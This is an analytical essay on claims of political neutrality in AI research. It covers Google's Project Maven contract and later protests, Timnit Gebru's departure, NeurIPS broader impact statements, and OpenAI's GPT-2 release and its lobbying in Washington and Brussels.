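On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told employees at a meeting that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in March 2019. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018), the Bend Bulletin's reprint of a New York Times report, attributes this to someone who knew what was said there. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes a Gizmodo report on Greene's reasons. She said that the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google had taken the work when it was pursuing military business more aggressively.

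Greene did not concede that the work was wrong. The employees had asked Google to cancel the project at once, but the company let the contract run for another nine months. Their warning about Google's reputation seems to have moved her more than their view of war, although the two are hard to separate because their moral objection had caused the bad publicity.

Six days later Pichai published the policy the employees had asked for, in a much weaker form. Google set out seven objectives for its AI, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application it would not pursue. It ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, but where there was a material risk of harm it could proceed if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the harm. It ruled out weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose was to cause or directly facilitate injury.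 It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms" and anything whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Pichai said Google would keep working with governments and the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work. Eric Schmidt, Google's former executive chairman, who was still a technical adviser to its parent company, Alphabet, kept his seat on the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon.

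These rules may not have excluded Maven. A system that labels objects for an analyst does not have injury as its principal purpose, so a critic would have to show that it directly facilitates injury. The surveillance rule depended on norms that Google did not name, and the company would judge every case itself. Kelleher's headline called the pledge vague. That was a fair description of these rules, but the ban on AI for use in weapons was clear enough that employees later cited it against the company.

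Google also kept a qualified version of the tool argument. In judging a project, it would consider whether it was providing a general-purpose tool, integrating tools for a customer or building a custom system. The distinction is sensible, because a supplier who builds a custom system knows more about how it will be used. But a company can most easily benefit from the distinction by describing custom work as general, which is roughly what Google had done with Maven.

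### Whether refusing was also a political choice

The Defense Department justified Maven by arguing that machine learning was critical to "maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". People who accepted that argument believed that an American company weakened its own country's forces by refusing the work. In October 2018 Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. That month Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote on the company's blog that withdrawing from military work would make it harder for Microsoft to take part in the debate about responsible use. Both companies already had Pentagon contracts, so both men were also defending their own business.

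Koster had argued in 1970 that a university takes a political step when it accepts a weapons contract. If that is right, a company that refuses such contracts as a matter of policy also takes a political step and cannot claim to be neutral.

The Google employees who protested could have agreed that refusing weapons work is political, since they had never claimed to be neutral and were asking the company to act on a moral view. The argument is a good reply to someone who thinks refusing keeps a company out of politics, but it does not show that the employees chose the wrong politics. They could also have added that their proposed rule covered every country's armed forces, while the contract served only the American military. The Pentagon's supporters had an answer to that too, which was that such a rule has uneven effects if rival governments do not let their companies refuse.

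VentureBeat mentioned a more practical defence of the contract, that "another company will happily step in" if Google declines. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that refusal endangers the country. More than 100 companies had attended an industry event about Maven in October 2017. If one of them could do the job as well as Google, the Pentagon lost little when Google left. Otherwise, Google's refusal mattered a great deal, but so would its share of the responsibility for any strikes its software made possible. VentureBeat replied that a company with Google's income had no economic need to make tools of war, and might alienate customers and governments abroad by doing so.

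Russell told Hsu that if a treaty banned autonomous weapons, Google's researchers could work on defence "without worrying that the AI would be used to kill people". Such a treaty would have dealt with the fears about KAIST, but it would have done less about Maven, where human analysts reviewed the images and the academics objected to the strikes themselves.

Google's experience gives some support to Smith's point about influence. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped a contract after the 2018 protests. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, quotes the report and treats the officials' caution as useful to people who wanted limits on military AI. A protest that makes a company a less trusted supplier may reduce its say in how the armed forces use AI, but it also makes the armed forces'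 threats and offers less effective. The second effect may matter more to opponents of the work.

### Keeping politics out of the office

News of Maven had spread through Google's internal mailing lists, and management soon began policing them. On 23 August 2019 the company published community guidelines telling staff that sharing ideas with colleagues helped build community, but that disrupting the workday for a "raging debate over politics or the latest news story" did not (Morris 2019, *Google Cracks Down on Internal Political Debates*). Google was also building a tool for employees to flag problematic posts, and was hiring or assigning moderators for its message boards, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Doesn’t Want Staff Debating Politics at Work Anymore* (2019). A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the rules covered mailing lists and all internal conversations.

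Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, thought the company had learned from the protest. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), by a Fortune reporter who shares her surname, quotes her as saying that Google shut down many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network. "It is harder to organize internally now," she said. She had left by then, and Google might have had other reasons to close old systems, but its 2019 rules are good evidence that it wanted less argument on the systems that remained.

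Google also dismissed several activist employees in 2019, and officials at the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces private-sector workers' rights, took up their case. Fortune (2021) reported that the company settled with one of them during the trial. The judge had ordered Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, to answer questions from the fired workers' lawyer.

The largest confrontation concerned Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. The No Tech For Apartheid campaign wanted Google to abandon the contract. Its members said the Israeli armed forces were using the technology in the war in Gaza, which Google denied. On 16 April 2024, protesters staged sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine of them.

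Google fired 28 people within two days (Alba and Love, 2024, *Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers for staging sit-in protest*), and more firings followed. According to a complaint to the labor board, Google dismissed or placed on leave about 50 people (Claims Journal, 2024). Google said that the protesters had physically impeded their colleagues and kept them out of company facilities. The organizers called the firings "a flagrant act of retaliation" and told Axios that some of the people dismissed had not directly taken part (*Google fires 28 employees over protest of cloud contract with Israel*, 2024). Google told HR Dive that it had "carefully confirmed and reconfirmed" that everyone it fired had been involved in the disruption.

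If Google was right about the facts, an employer can reasonably object to people who occupy offices and stop others from working. But Pichai went further. On 18 April he sent the staff a note about merging research teams, also published as *Building for our AI future* (Pichai, 2024). In its last section, headed "Mission first", he told them that Google was a business and no place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He did not mention the sit-ins or Gaza, as Quartz pointed out. An employee could fall under Pichai's rule for quietly criticizing Nimbus on a message board, without occupying an office or stopping anyone from working.

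Pichai wrote that Google had a duty to be "an objective and trusted provider of information" for people all over the world, and concluded that employees should not argue about such things at work. ICRAC had also appealed to Google's worldwide users in its 2018 letter, but concluded that the company should not serve one country's military. Pichai's premise supports a demand for unbiased search results, but it is hard to see how it supports silence about a cloud contract with a government at war.

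Gorn and the ACM's other leaders were researchers, and they had used the word "politics" to explain why their own profession should keep quiet about military uses of computing. At Google, researchers and engineers brought up those uses themselves, and management told them to stay out of politics. This also reversed the Kalven committee's rule that an institution should stay neutral and leave debate to its members, since Google made the contracts and asked its staff not to debate them at the office.

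Barak's argument about colleagues who disagree defends the employer better than Pichai did. Google employed people with every view of the war in Gaza, and some would have found it difficult to work beside a sit-in about it. Roberts (2024), in *Google CEO’s new memo on employee activism echoes progressive villain Coinbase*, compared the memo with the policy of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange whose chief executive told staff in 2020 to give up politics at work. Some Coinbase employees resigned and the press was hostile, but by 2024 Google, a much larger company, could adopt similar language.

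The dismissed workers did not accept that they had been political. They said they had been discussing their working conditions, which included building software that Google sold to governments such as Israel's, according to The Washington Post's *Fired Google Workers Who Protested Israel Deal File Complaint With Labor Board* (2024). They had a legal reason to say so, because American labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions. The charge on the labor board's docket, NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024), alleges retaliation for such "concerted activities". The case was still open a year later. In a similar case at Microsoft, a board attorney found that the company could lawfully fire two workers who had organized a Gaza protest at its headquarters, because the event was not clearly enough tied to their jobs, according to Law360's *NLRB Atty. OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest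 Firings*.

Workers therefore have a legal incentive to describe a moral objection as a workplace grievance, and both sides at Google had reasons to deny that their own conduct was political. Researchers still sometimes used the language of neutrality. In early 2026 Alexander Turner, then a scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, wrote to Pichai and two other executives to ask Google to stop serving US immigration agencies. He said that he had no problem with lawful administrations of either party and that his concern was "not about politics". This was a fair claim of nonpartisanship, but he received no reply.

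Employees had also lost some of their bargaining power. Laura Nolan blamed layoffs, cost-cutting and managers' belief that AI might replace engineers. In July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition with 4,500 names to Pichai and three other executives, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). The petition had more signatures than the Maven letter had in its first weeks, but these employees were asking to keep their jobs, while those in 2018 had argued partly by threatening to leave.

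### The end of the weapons pledge

In February 2025 Google replaced its AI Principles, dropping the list of applications it would not pursue. The new principles made three general commitments, to bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. James Manyika, a senior executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the change in a post, Google's *Responsible AI*, but did not mention weapons or surveillance.

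Their first reason was that AI had changed. They wrote that it had been "a niche research topic in the lab" in 2018, but that billions of people now used it and countless organizations built on it. Governments and international bodies had also published their own frameworks. These changes are reasons to update outdated rules and rely on common standards, but they do not explain why Google should drop the ban on weapons in particular. A company can refuse to build weapons with a general-purpose technology as easily as with a specialized one, though enforcing the ban may be harder because customers can use a general model in ways its maker never sees.

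Their second reason was openly political. Manyika and Hassabis wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They said companies and governments that shared the values of freedom, equality and respect for human rights should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". The Pentagon's supporters had made a similar argument to Google in 2018. Ten months after Pichai had asked employees not to debate politics at work, the company took a position on one of the largest political questions they had been debating.

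Google could reply that this was strategy and not politics, or that favouring democracy is not partisan. The second reply is sound on partisanship, since politicians of both American parties would agree. But it doesn't show that a decision about arming governments is outside politics, or that only the people who object to it are being political.

Google kept some of the 2018 language. It still promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to weigh whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks. It also still considered whether a project needed custom research or relied on general-purpose technology that was already widely available. The 2018 principles had forbidden weapons even when they passed that test. The new principles dropped that ban, which gave the old tool argument more weight than it had carried in 2018. The next year Google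 agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose.

In 2018 Hassabis and Google DeepMind signed a stricter pledge, organized by the Future of Life Institute, to take no part in developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. By Turner's count, 5,218 people have signed it. The revised principles do not require Hassabis to break the pledge, but it covers only weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and would not have stopped Project Maven.

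## Value-neutral research at the machine learning conferences

Google's staff argued about Project Maven, a contract with a known customer. Most machine learning researchers publish general methods with no particular customer in mind, so they could regard the contract as somebody else's problem. Joseph Redmon gave up that view. He had created YOLO, a widely used system for finding objects in images, as a doctoral student at the University of Washington. In February 2020 he wrote on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and its threat to privacy. He added that for most of graduate school he had believed in the myth that science is apolitical.

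Redmon was commenting on a new NeurIPS rule that required authors to discuss the social consequences of their work. A study of the field's most influential papers soon showed that they usually left this subject out.

### What a hundred papers valued

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) report in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* that hardly anyone argues in print that machine learning is neutral. They found the belief expressed more casually, in claims that long-term effects are too hard to predict, that society is outside a machine learning researcher's expertise, or that critics should blame whoever deployed a system with bad data (the tool argument).

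They took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another leading conference, for the years 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They chose highly cited papers rather than a random sample because they thought influential papers both reflect and shape what a field admires. Six annotators read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every quality that a sentence treated as desirable in research. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, added other values as they found them, and ended with 59. They also rated how well each paper connected its project to a social need and noted whether it discussed possible harm.

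Performance, usually meaning higher accuracy than earlier systems, appeared as a value in 96 percent of the papers. Generalization, or working well on new data and tasks, appeared in 89 percent, followed by building on past work (88), quantitative evidence (85), efficiency (84) and novelty (77). No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight percent named no social need, and 17 percent named one without explaining how the research connected to it. Only 4 percent justified the connection rigorously. Ninety-eight of the 100 papers did not mention any possible harm, although some dealt with identifying people in images or swapping faces in video.

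Authors with corporate affiliations appeared on 24 percent of the papers from 2008–09 and on 55 percent of those from 2018–19. If corporate funding is included, the share of papers with ties to companies rose from 45 to 79 percent.

Birhane and colleagues concluded that the discipline "is not value-neutral". Their counts are good evidence of what authors expected reviewers to reward. But most of the 59 values concern which projects are worth doing, and the value-free ideal allows values to guide that choice. Nor are researchers claiming that their work has no politics when they leave harm out of a short conference paper.

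Their better argument against the ideal is about how performance is measured. The influential papers averaged correctness over all predictions, weighting each one equally, and didn't discuss the choice. Suppose one model is right on 95 percent of a majority that makes up nine tenths of the data, but on only 60 percent of the minority. A second model is right on 91 percent of the majority and 85 percent of the minority. The first has the higher average, 91.5 percent against 90.4, but many people would prefer the second. A researcher can report both averages as fact, but calling the first model better means deciding how much the minority's errors matter. Researchers could avoid this judgement by publishing the results for each group without ranking the models, in line with Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities and leave decisions to others, but the field's habit of rewarding the best score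 discourages that.

Birhane and colleagues also argued that the dominant values concentrate power. Only 15 percent of the papers that valued efficiency also valued needing few resources, and many presented efficiency as a way to build larger systems. This is evidence of why the researchers wanted efficiency, but a cheaper method may help a poor laboratory even if its inventors never mention such laboratories.

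Pairs of annotators double-checked 40 percent of the papers. They agreed on 87 percent of decisions about individual values. Agreement on which values a paper contained was only moderate after correction for chance, though it was higher for social need and harm. These results show that the team applied its scheme fairly consistently, but readers with other politics might have designed a different one. The team disclosed its outlook, which drew on community organizing and critical theory, so that others could look for bias.

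The study cannot show that company money produced these values. It counted values across both periods together, so it does not show whether priorities changed as corporate ties grew, and it describes the two trends only as consistent with each other. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), which used automated methods to apply a similar idea to many more papers, left the relation between values and funding for future work. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), by Ravit Dotan and Smitha Milli, had already made part of the argument, presenting the rise of deep learning as a change that favoured some social values over others. Dotan then joined the team that annotated the hundred papers, and their study won a distinguished paper award at the 2022 conference on fairness, accountability and transparency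 (FAccT), according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the winners of the FAccT2022 distinguished paper awards!* (2022).

### The broader impact statement

The NeurIPS rule originated in the ACM, whose members had argued about social responsibility since 1958. On 29 March 2018, three weeks after Project Maven became public, Brent Hecht and other members of the ACM's Future of Computing Academy proposed that peer reviewers ask authors about the negative effects of their work as well as the benefits. According to Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, the proposal aimed to make impacts more visible and to encourage research on reducing the harmful ones. They see such proposals as a challenge to the value-free ideal, which they say has dominated scientific thinking since the 1960s.

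In early 2020 the NeurIPS organizers told all authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work, "both positive and negative". They wanted the field to consider malicious uses and the consequences of failure. Researchers with very theoretical papers could write that the section did not apply. Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but the call for papers also warned that the conference might reject work on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara and colleagues think the combination invited confusion.

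Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed researchers about the requirement to write a broader impact statement. Fifty replied, about three quarters of whom had submitted papers that year. Some thought their theoretical work was so far from any application that the exercise was speculative. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others called the statement a bureaucratic constraint or a burden on overworked people. Fifty-six percent disagreed with framing the requirement as "broader impact." Most of those who had written a statement spent less than two hours on it, and more than three quarters believed the conference had ignored what they wrote. Since Abuhamad and Rheault recruited through social media and research mailing lists, the percentages describe only the people who answered.

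Several respondents said they did not feel qualified to assess social effects, a position close to Peter Denning's rule for the ACM. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, take the objection seriously, noting that nobody would ask a social scientist whether a fairness method is computationally feasible. They also point out that AI researchers know their methods' limitations and likely applications better than most people do. Both points can be true, because a researcher who knows that a system fails on dark images may still be poorly equipped to predict what a police force will do with it.

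There was a discouraging precedent in nanoscience. When a British funding body asked applicants to list environmental, health and social risks, most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. Those who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

### What authors wrote

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers at the 2020 conference. The average statement was 169 words long. About 10 percent of the papers effectively opted out, some with only the words "Not applicable". The rate was 2 percent in applications and about 25 percent in theory, so most theory papers included some attempt at a statement even though their authors were allowed to skip it. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper introducing the large language model GPT-3.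 Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on analyzing misuse, fairness and energy use.

Words related to "positive" occurred on average 4.6 times per statement and words related to "negative" 3.6 times, though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure. In a closer reading of 300 statements, Nanayakkara and colleagues found that some authors left out negative consequences entirely. Others wrote that consequences depended on how people applied the work and were therefore hard to discuss, which repeats the tool argument in a section meant to make authors look past it. Bias came up in 24 percent of the 300 statements, privacy in 19 percent and effects on jobs in 6 percent. Ashurst and colleagues' list of the most common words for areas of application includes "medical", "robots" and "surveillance", but no words for weapons or armed forces, two years after the Google protest.

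The requirement clearly changed what authors wrote, since almost none of the influential papers from 2018 and 2019 had mentioned harm. It is much less clear whether it changed their research. Authors wrote the statements after finishing the work, when it was too late to choose another project, and they had little to gain from candour. A third of the papers had both academic and company authors, and 13 percent had someone from Google, so many writers also had an employer's reputation to consider.

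In 2021 the new NeurIPS program chairs dropped the impact statements that had been compulsory in 2020. They said that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. They replaced the statements with a checklist, mostly about reproducibility and good scientific practice, that included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" The 2020 statements had not counted towards the page limit, but under the new rules a discussion of harm did. The organizers gave authors an extra page, which they could use for something else. The checklist became a model for other conferences. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main conferences on language processing, based its own largely on the NeurIPS version.

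### Did ethics review politicise the field?

Besides the statements, the 2020 experiment let reviewers flag papers for ethical concerns, and ethics advisers examined the flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. That December Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher at the University of Washington, protested on Twitter that NeurIPS was rejecting papers on the ethics advisers' recommendation. He asked how the conference would guard against their ideological biases, and since when scientific conferences had policed the politics of submissions. His complaint led to a bitter public quarrel with other researchers, which he described the following month in the magazine *Quillette* as a case of cancel culture.

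Domingos was defending something close to institutional neutrality. A conference that excludes sound work because the organizers disapprove of the work's uses has taken a collective position, and this harms dissenters more than a public statement would, because young researchers need these publications for their careers. Prunkl and colleagues were sympathetic to the requirement, but they also listed polarisation among its risks and warned that scientific articles might become more politicised.

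Evidence suggests that ethics review works badly where a field has not agreed on its standards. In 2015 an ACM networking conference received a study of internet censorship that had tested access to websites through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge or consent. After long debates, the committee published the paper with a note at the top about the ethical controversy. Research on the boards that approve experiments on human subjects has also found that their verdicts vary widely from board to board.

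The first reply to Domingos is that the ethics review affected few papers. The 2020 conference received more than 9,000 submissions, and the chairs sent 13 to the ethics advisers. Four were rejected, and seven were accepted on condition that their authors revise the impact section or remove problematic datasets. So few interventions, many of them about data and disclosure, do not look much like political policing. This does not prove that the four rejections were fair. To judge that, an outsider would need to read the papers and the advice on them.

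Defenders of ethics review could add that peer review had never been free of values. Reviewers who reward a small gain in accuracy and ignore the people in the dataset are already making a value judgment, as the study of the hundred papers suggests. This is a reason to doubt that ordinary review is neutral, but the worry about bias remains, because adding a contested moral standard to a technical one can still give reviewers more room to punish views they dislike. A narrow rule, such as requiring consent from the people in a study, leaves them less room than a general instruction to consider effects on society.

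The argument continued after the statements were dropped. *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* (Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) describes heated debates in which people meant different things by "ethical research". Someone may support rules on consent and still oppose any judgement about how others will eventually use a method.

### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS still requires the checklist in 2026. Under its handbook, authors need no section called "broader impacts" but should consider possible negative effects and may discuss them anywhere in the paper. Answering "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason for rejection. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the program chairs can do so on ethical grounds, "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". Accepted papers must disclose who paid for the work and any other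 financial relationships from the previous three years that might appear to have influenced it.

The conference's code of ethics goes further than the checklist. NeurIPS does not accept research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems", and it strongly discourages work that could be used to deny people privacy, free speech and other rights. The weapons rule has the same gap as Google's 2018 ban, because it would exclude a paper on making a warhead deadlier but probably not one on recognising vehicles in drone footage. Even so, the rule is a collective moral position, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that NeurIPS is a site of science and not policy.

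The handbook's entry on institutional eligibility only refers to guidelines from the US State Department. A conference bound by American law may have no choice, but this is a reason to doubt that an international scientific meeting can stay neutral between states.

ICML has kept its impact statement. The 2026 call for papers doesn't count the statement toward the eight-page limit, so authors lose no space by writing one. ICML exempts position papers, which argue for a point of view, because the paper itself should explain the impact. In 2025 ICML also told authors who used datasets containing copyrighted material to address this in the statement. But the conference has made the requirement easy to meet. Its 2024 call for papers gave authors with nothing particular to report a stock sentence, which said that the work had many potential consequences and that none needed highlighting. One of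 the researchers who answered Abuhamad and Rheault in 2020 had predicted that statements would become pro forma.

### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

While Domingos and his critics argued about ethics review at a conference, a larger dispute was under way about Google's review of its own researchers. Timnit Gebru, who led the company's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, was known for a 2018 study with Joy Buolamwini. It found that commercial systems for classifying gender from photographs made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Gebru had also co-founded Black in AI, a group for Black researchers in the field.

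In autumn 2020 Gebru, Mitchell, the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender and others submitted a paper called "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" to FAccT. They asked whether language models, which learn to predict words from huge amounts of text, had grown too big. Training such models used a great deal of energy, they argued, and text gathered indiscriminately from the web over-represented dominant views and contained prejudices that nobody could check at that scale. They also argued that readers would attribute meaning to fluent output from a system that only combined patterns of words. The paper did not accuse Google of anything in particular, but the company relied on language models in its search engine.

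Google's managers told Gebru in November to withdraw the paper or remove the names of the company's employees. She replied that she would work out a leaving date unless Google met her conditions, which included telling her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, criticising her treatment and Google's efforts on diversity. On 2 December she announced on Twitter that Google had dismissed her.

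Google maintained that she had resigned. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, although the company required two weeks' notice. He said it fell below Google's standard for publication because it ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. By his account, Gebru had said she would leave unless Google met her conditions, and the company had accepted her decision.

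Gebru answered that she had offered to discuss a date and had not resigned. Both sides agreed that she had set conditions and mentioned leaving, but they disagreed about whether that was a resignation. The most telling evidence is the message in which a Google vice-president accepted her resignation. The vice-president made her departure immediate and gave as a reason that her email to the mailing list was not how a manager should behave. Employers do not normally need a complaint about conduct to accept a resignation, so "dismissal" seems the better description, even if she had given Google an opportunity to call it a resignation.

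Dean's criticism of the paper was scientifically legitimate, and outside reviewers could have asked for the missing references. But Google may not normally have enforced such standards. Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher at Google, wrote that internal reviewers had checked his papers for confidential material but never for the quality of their literature reviews. Later that month, Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" and had asked some authors to take a more positive tone. A company may decide what its staff publish under its name, but if it treats research critical of its products more strictly than other research, readers cannot take the published results as a fair sample of what its scientists found.

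More than 2,600 Google employees and over 4,000 academics and other supporters signed a protest letter. They called Gebru's dismissal retaliation and asked Google to explain its decision and commit to research integrity and academic freedom. Members of her team wrote separately to ask for her reinstatement. Pichai told staff on 9 December that he was sorry her departure had led some of them to question their place at Google. He promised a review of what had happened but did not say the decision was wrong.

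The Ethical AI team lost both its leaders within three months. Google suspended Mitchell's access to its systems in January 2021, after she searched her correspondence for evidence about Gebru's treatment, and dismissed her in February for moving confidential files out of the company. It put Marian Croak, an engineering executive, in charge of its responsible AI work, and changed its procedures for reviewing papers and handling some departures. Samy Bengio, the senior research manager Gebru had reported to, resigned in April. FAccT, which published the paper in March with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", suspended Google's sponsorship.

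Google continued this work after these losses, and Croak said in May 2021 that the company planned to double its AI ethics staff to 200. Staff numbers are a poor measure, though, of whether those researchers could publish criticism of their employer. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in December 2021 with $3.7 million, mostly from foundations, and her former colleague Alex Hanna left Google to join it two months later.

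## Policy teams, lobbying and election money at AI companies

In December 2015, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, announced it as a non-profit laboratory that would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders" and encourage its researchers to publish. Such a laboratory would have had no commercial reason to control research papers the way Google did five years later, when Timnit Gebru left.

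Claiming to serve everyone has a similar appeal to the five claims to neutrality, because an organization that works for all of humanity appears to take nobody's side. But it still has to decide what is good for people who disagree about that. OpenAI made some of these decisions in its April 2018 charter, where it declared that its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity and promised not to help anyone use advanced AI to harm people or "unduly concentrate power". It also wrote that advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough, and that it had to stay at the leading edge of the technology to influence its effects on society. Staying there was expensive. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm, and that July Microsoft invested $1 billion.

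### Policy work as research

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in fluent English, but published only a small version because people might use the full model to generate fake news, spam or messages impersonating others. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, its policy staff studied the risks with outside researchers. A Cornell team surveyed readers on how credible they found the text, and a group at the Middlebury Institute tested how extremists might adapt the model. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the 6.72 they gave the next largest version, and that OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

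By withholding the model, OpenAI accepted some responsibility for what strangers might do with its work, and so rejected the tool argument. It called the decision an experiment, and its staff measured the effects and published the results. But the decision also had a political purpose, because OpenAI wanted other laboratories to think harder about what they released and urged governments to monitor the technology's effects on society. Some academics thought the company was exaggerating the danger for publicity and preventing others from checking its work. In August 2019, two Brown University graduates published their own replica of the full model before OpenAI released the original.

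OpenAI had little to gain commercially from delaying GPT-2's release, because it eventually gave the model away. But in 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3. Keeping a model private could now be both a safety measure and a source of income, and outsiders could not easily tell which reason mattered more.

### Asking for rules in Washington, softening them in Brussels

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He proposed a federal agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted safety standards for dangerous capabilities and audits by independent experts.

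Critics suspected that licences would protect OpenAI from competitors. Altman had partly answered this by suggesting that the rules exempt smaller companies and open-source projects below the threshold. But a licence would still have burdened any newcomer trying to catch up with OpenAI, so the suspicion was reasonable even if he was sincere.

A month later *Time* magazine reported on documents that OpenAI had sent to European officials. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which puts heavy duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight on "high-risk" systems. Some legislators wanted to count general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September 2022, eight months before Altman's testimony, OpenAI had submitted a seven-page paper against this idea, arguing that GPT-3 was not "by itself" a high-risk system, though people could use it in high-risk ways.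 In May 2023 Altman told reporters that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the law, but he withdrew the remark within days. OpenAI told *Time* that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported their goal of safe AI.

Altman's positions in Washington and Brussels are less contradictory than they look, because they concerned different models. In Washington he wanted licences for models more powerful than any then on sale, and in Brussels OpenAI wanted regulators to judge an existing model by its uses. But the European position was a version of the tool argument, which OpenAI had rejected in 2019 when it withheld a much weaker model because of what people might do with it.

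OpenAI's lobbying probably had some effect, but Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments. In late 2023 the French, German and Italian governments also resisted binding duties on general-purpose models, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. The final law of 2024 does not treat these models as high-risk by default, but it does impose separate duties on their makers, with heavier ones for the most powerful models.

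By May 2025 Altman was telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a company released a powerful model would be "disastrous". The AI Now Institute cites the "pro-regulation" statements of 2023 as examples of the industry's fickle promises. A slightly kinder explanation is that Washington had changed. In 2023 senators of both parties wanted to hear about danger, and by 2025 the administration and many senators cared more about beating China. Even if so, the company's advice followed the preferences of the officials it was advising, which is a reason not to treat it as disinterested expertise.

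### Leaving to be believed

Miles Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018, worked on the staged release of GPT-2 and later led its policy research. In October 2024 he resigned and explained why in his newsletter. He wanted to publish more freely, because OpenAI had become so prominent that its reviewers examined everything from many angles. He also wanted to be less biased. He thought it was hard to be impartial about an organization while working there every day, and that people were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake.

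Brundage did not accuse OpenAI of suppressing his work. He had helped write its publication rules and thought some restrictions were reasonable for a company. He still encouraged others to work there. OpenAI offered to support his new research with money and early access to its models, but he had not decided whether to accept because this might compromise his independence or the appearance of it. Outside researchers can criticize a company more freely, but they may depend on it for access to the systems they study.

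In March 2025 OpenAI described its caution over GPT-2 as a product of an outdated way of thinking about safety. Brundage, who had by then left the company, replied publicly that the staged release had been fully consistent with OpenAI's later practice and accused the company of rewriting its history.

The economists who remained at OpenAI had much better data than Brundage could get outside the company. In September 2025, OpenAI researchers and academic colleagues published a study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, which no independent economist could have carried out without the company's help. Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the study, left OpenAI that month. *Wired* reported in December that he had written to colleagues in a parting message about a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's de facto advocacy arm. Other people told the magazine that OpenAI had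 become more reluctant to publish work on AI's possible economic harms, such as lost jobs.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal memo that the company should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects. He wrote that OpenAI was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world" and was therefore responsible for outcomes. A spokesperson said that the economic research team did rigorous work and studied where disruption might arise.

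Kwon's reply is an unusually frank rejection of professed neutrality. It is reasonable, because a company that puts AI into millions of workplaces should do more than describe the consequences. But it does not address Cunningham's complaint, which was about what happens to research when its publisher has a stake in the findings. *Wired* relied largely on anonymous sources, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI held back. As with Google's research after its "sensitive topics" review, outsiders cannot know which results OpenAI chose not to publish.

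### What the companies spent on lobbying

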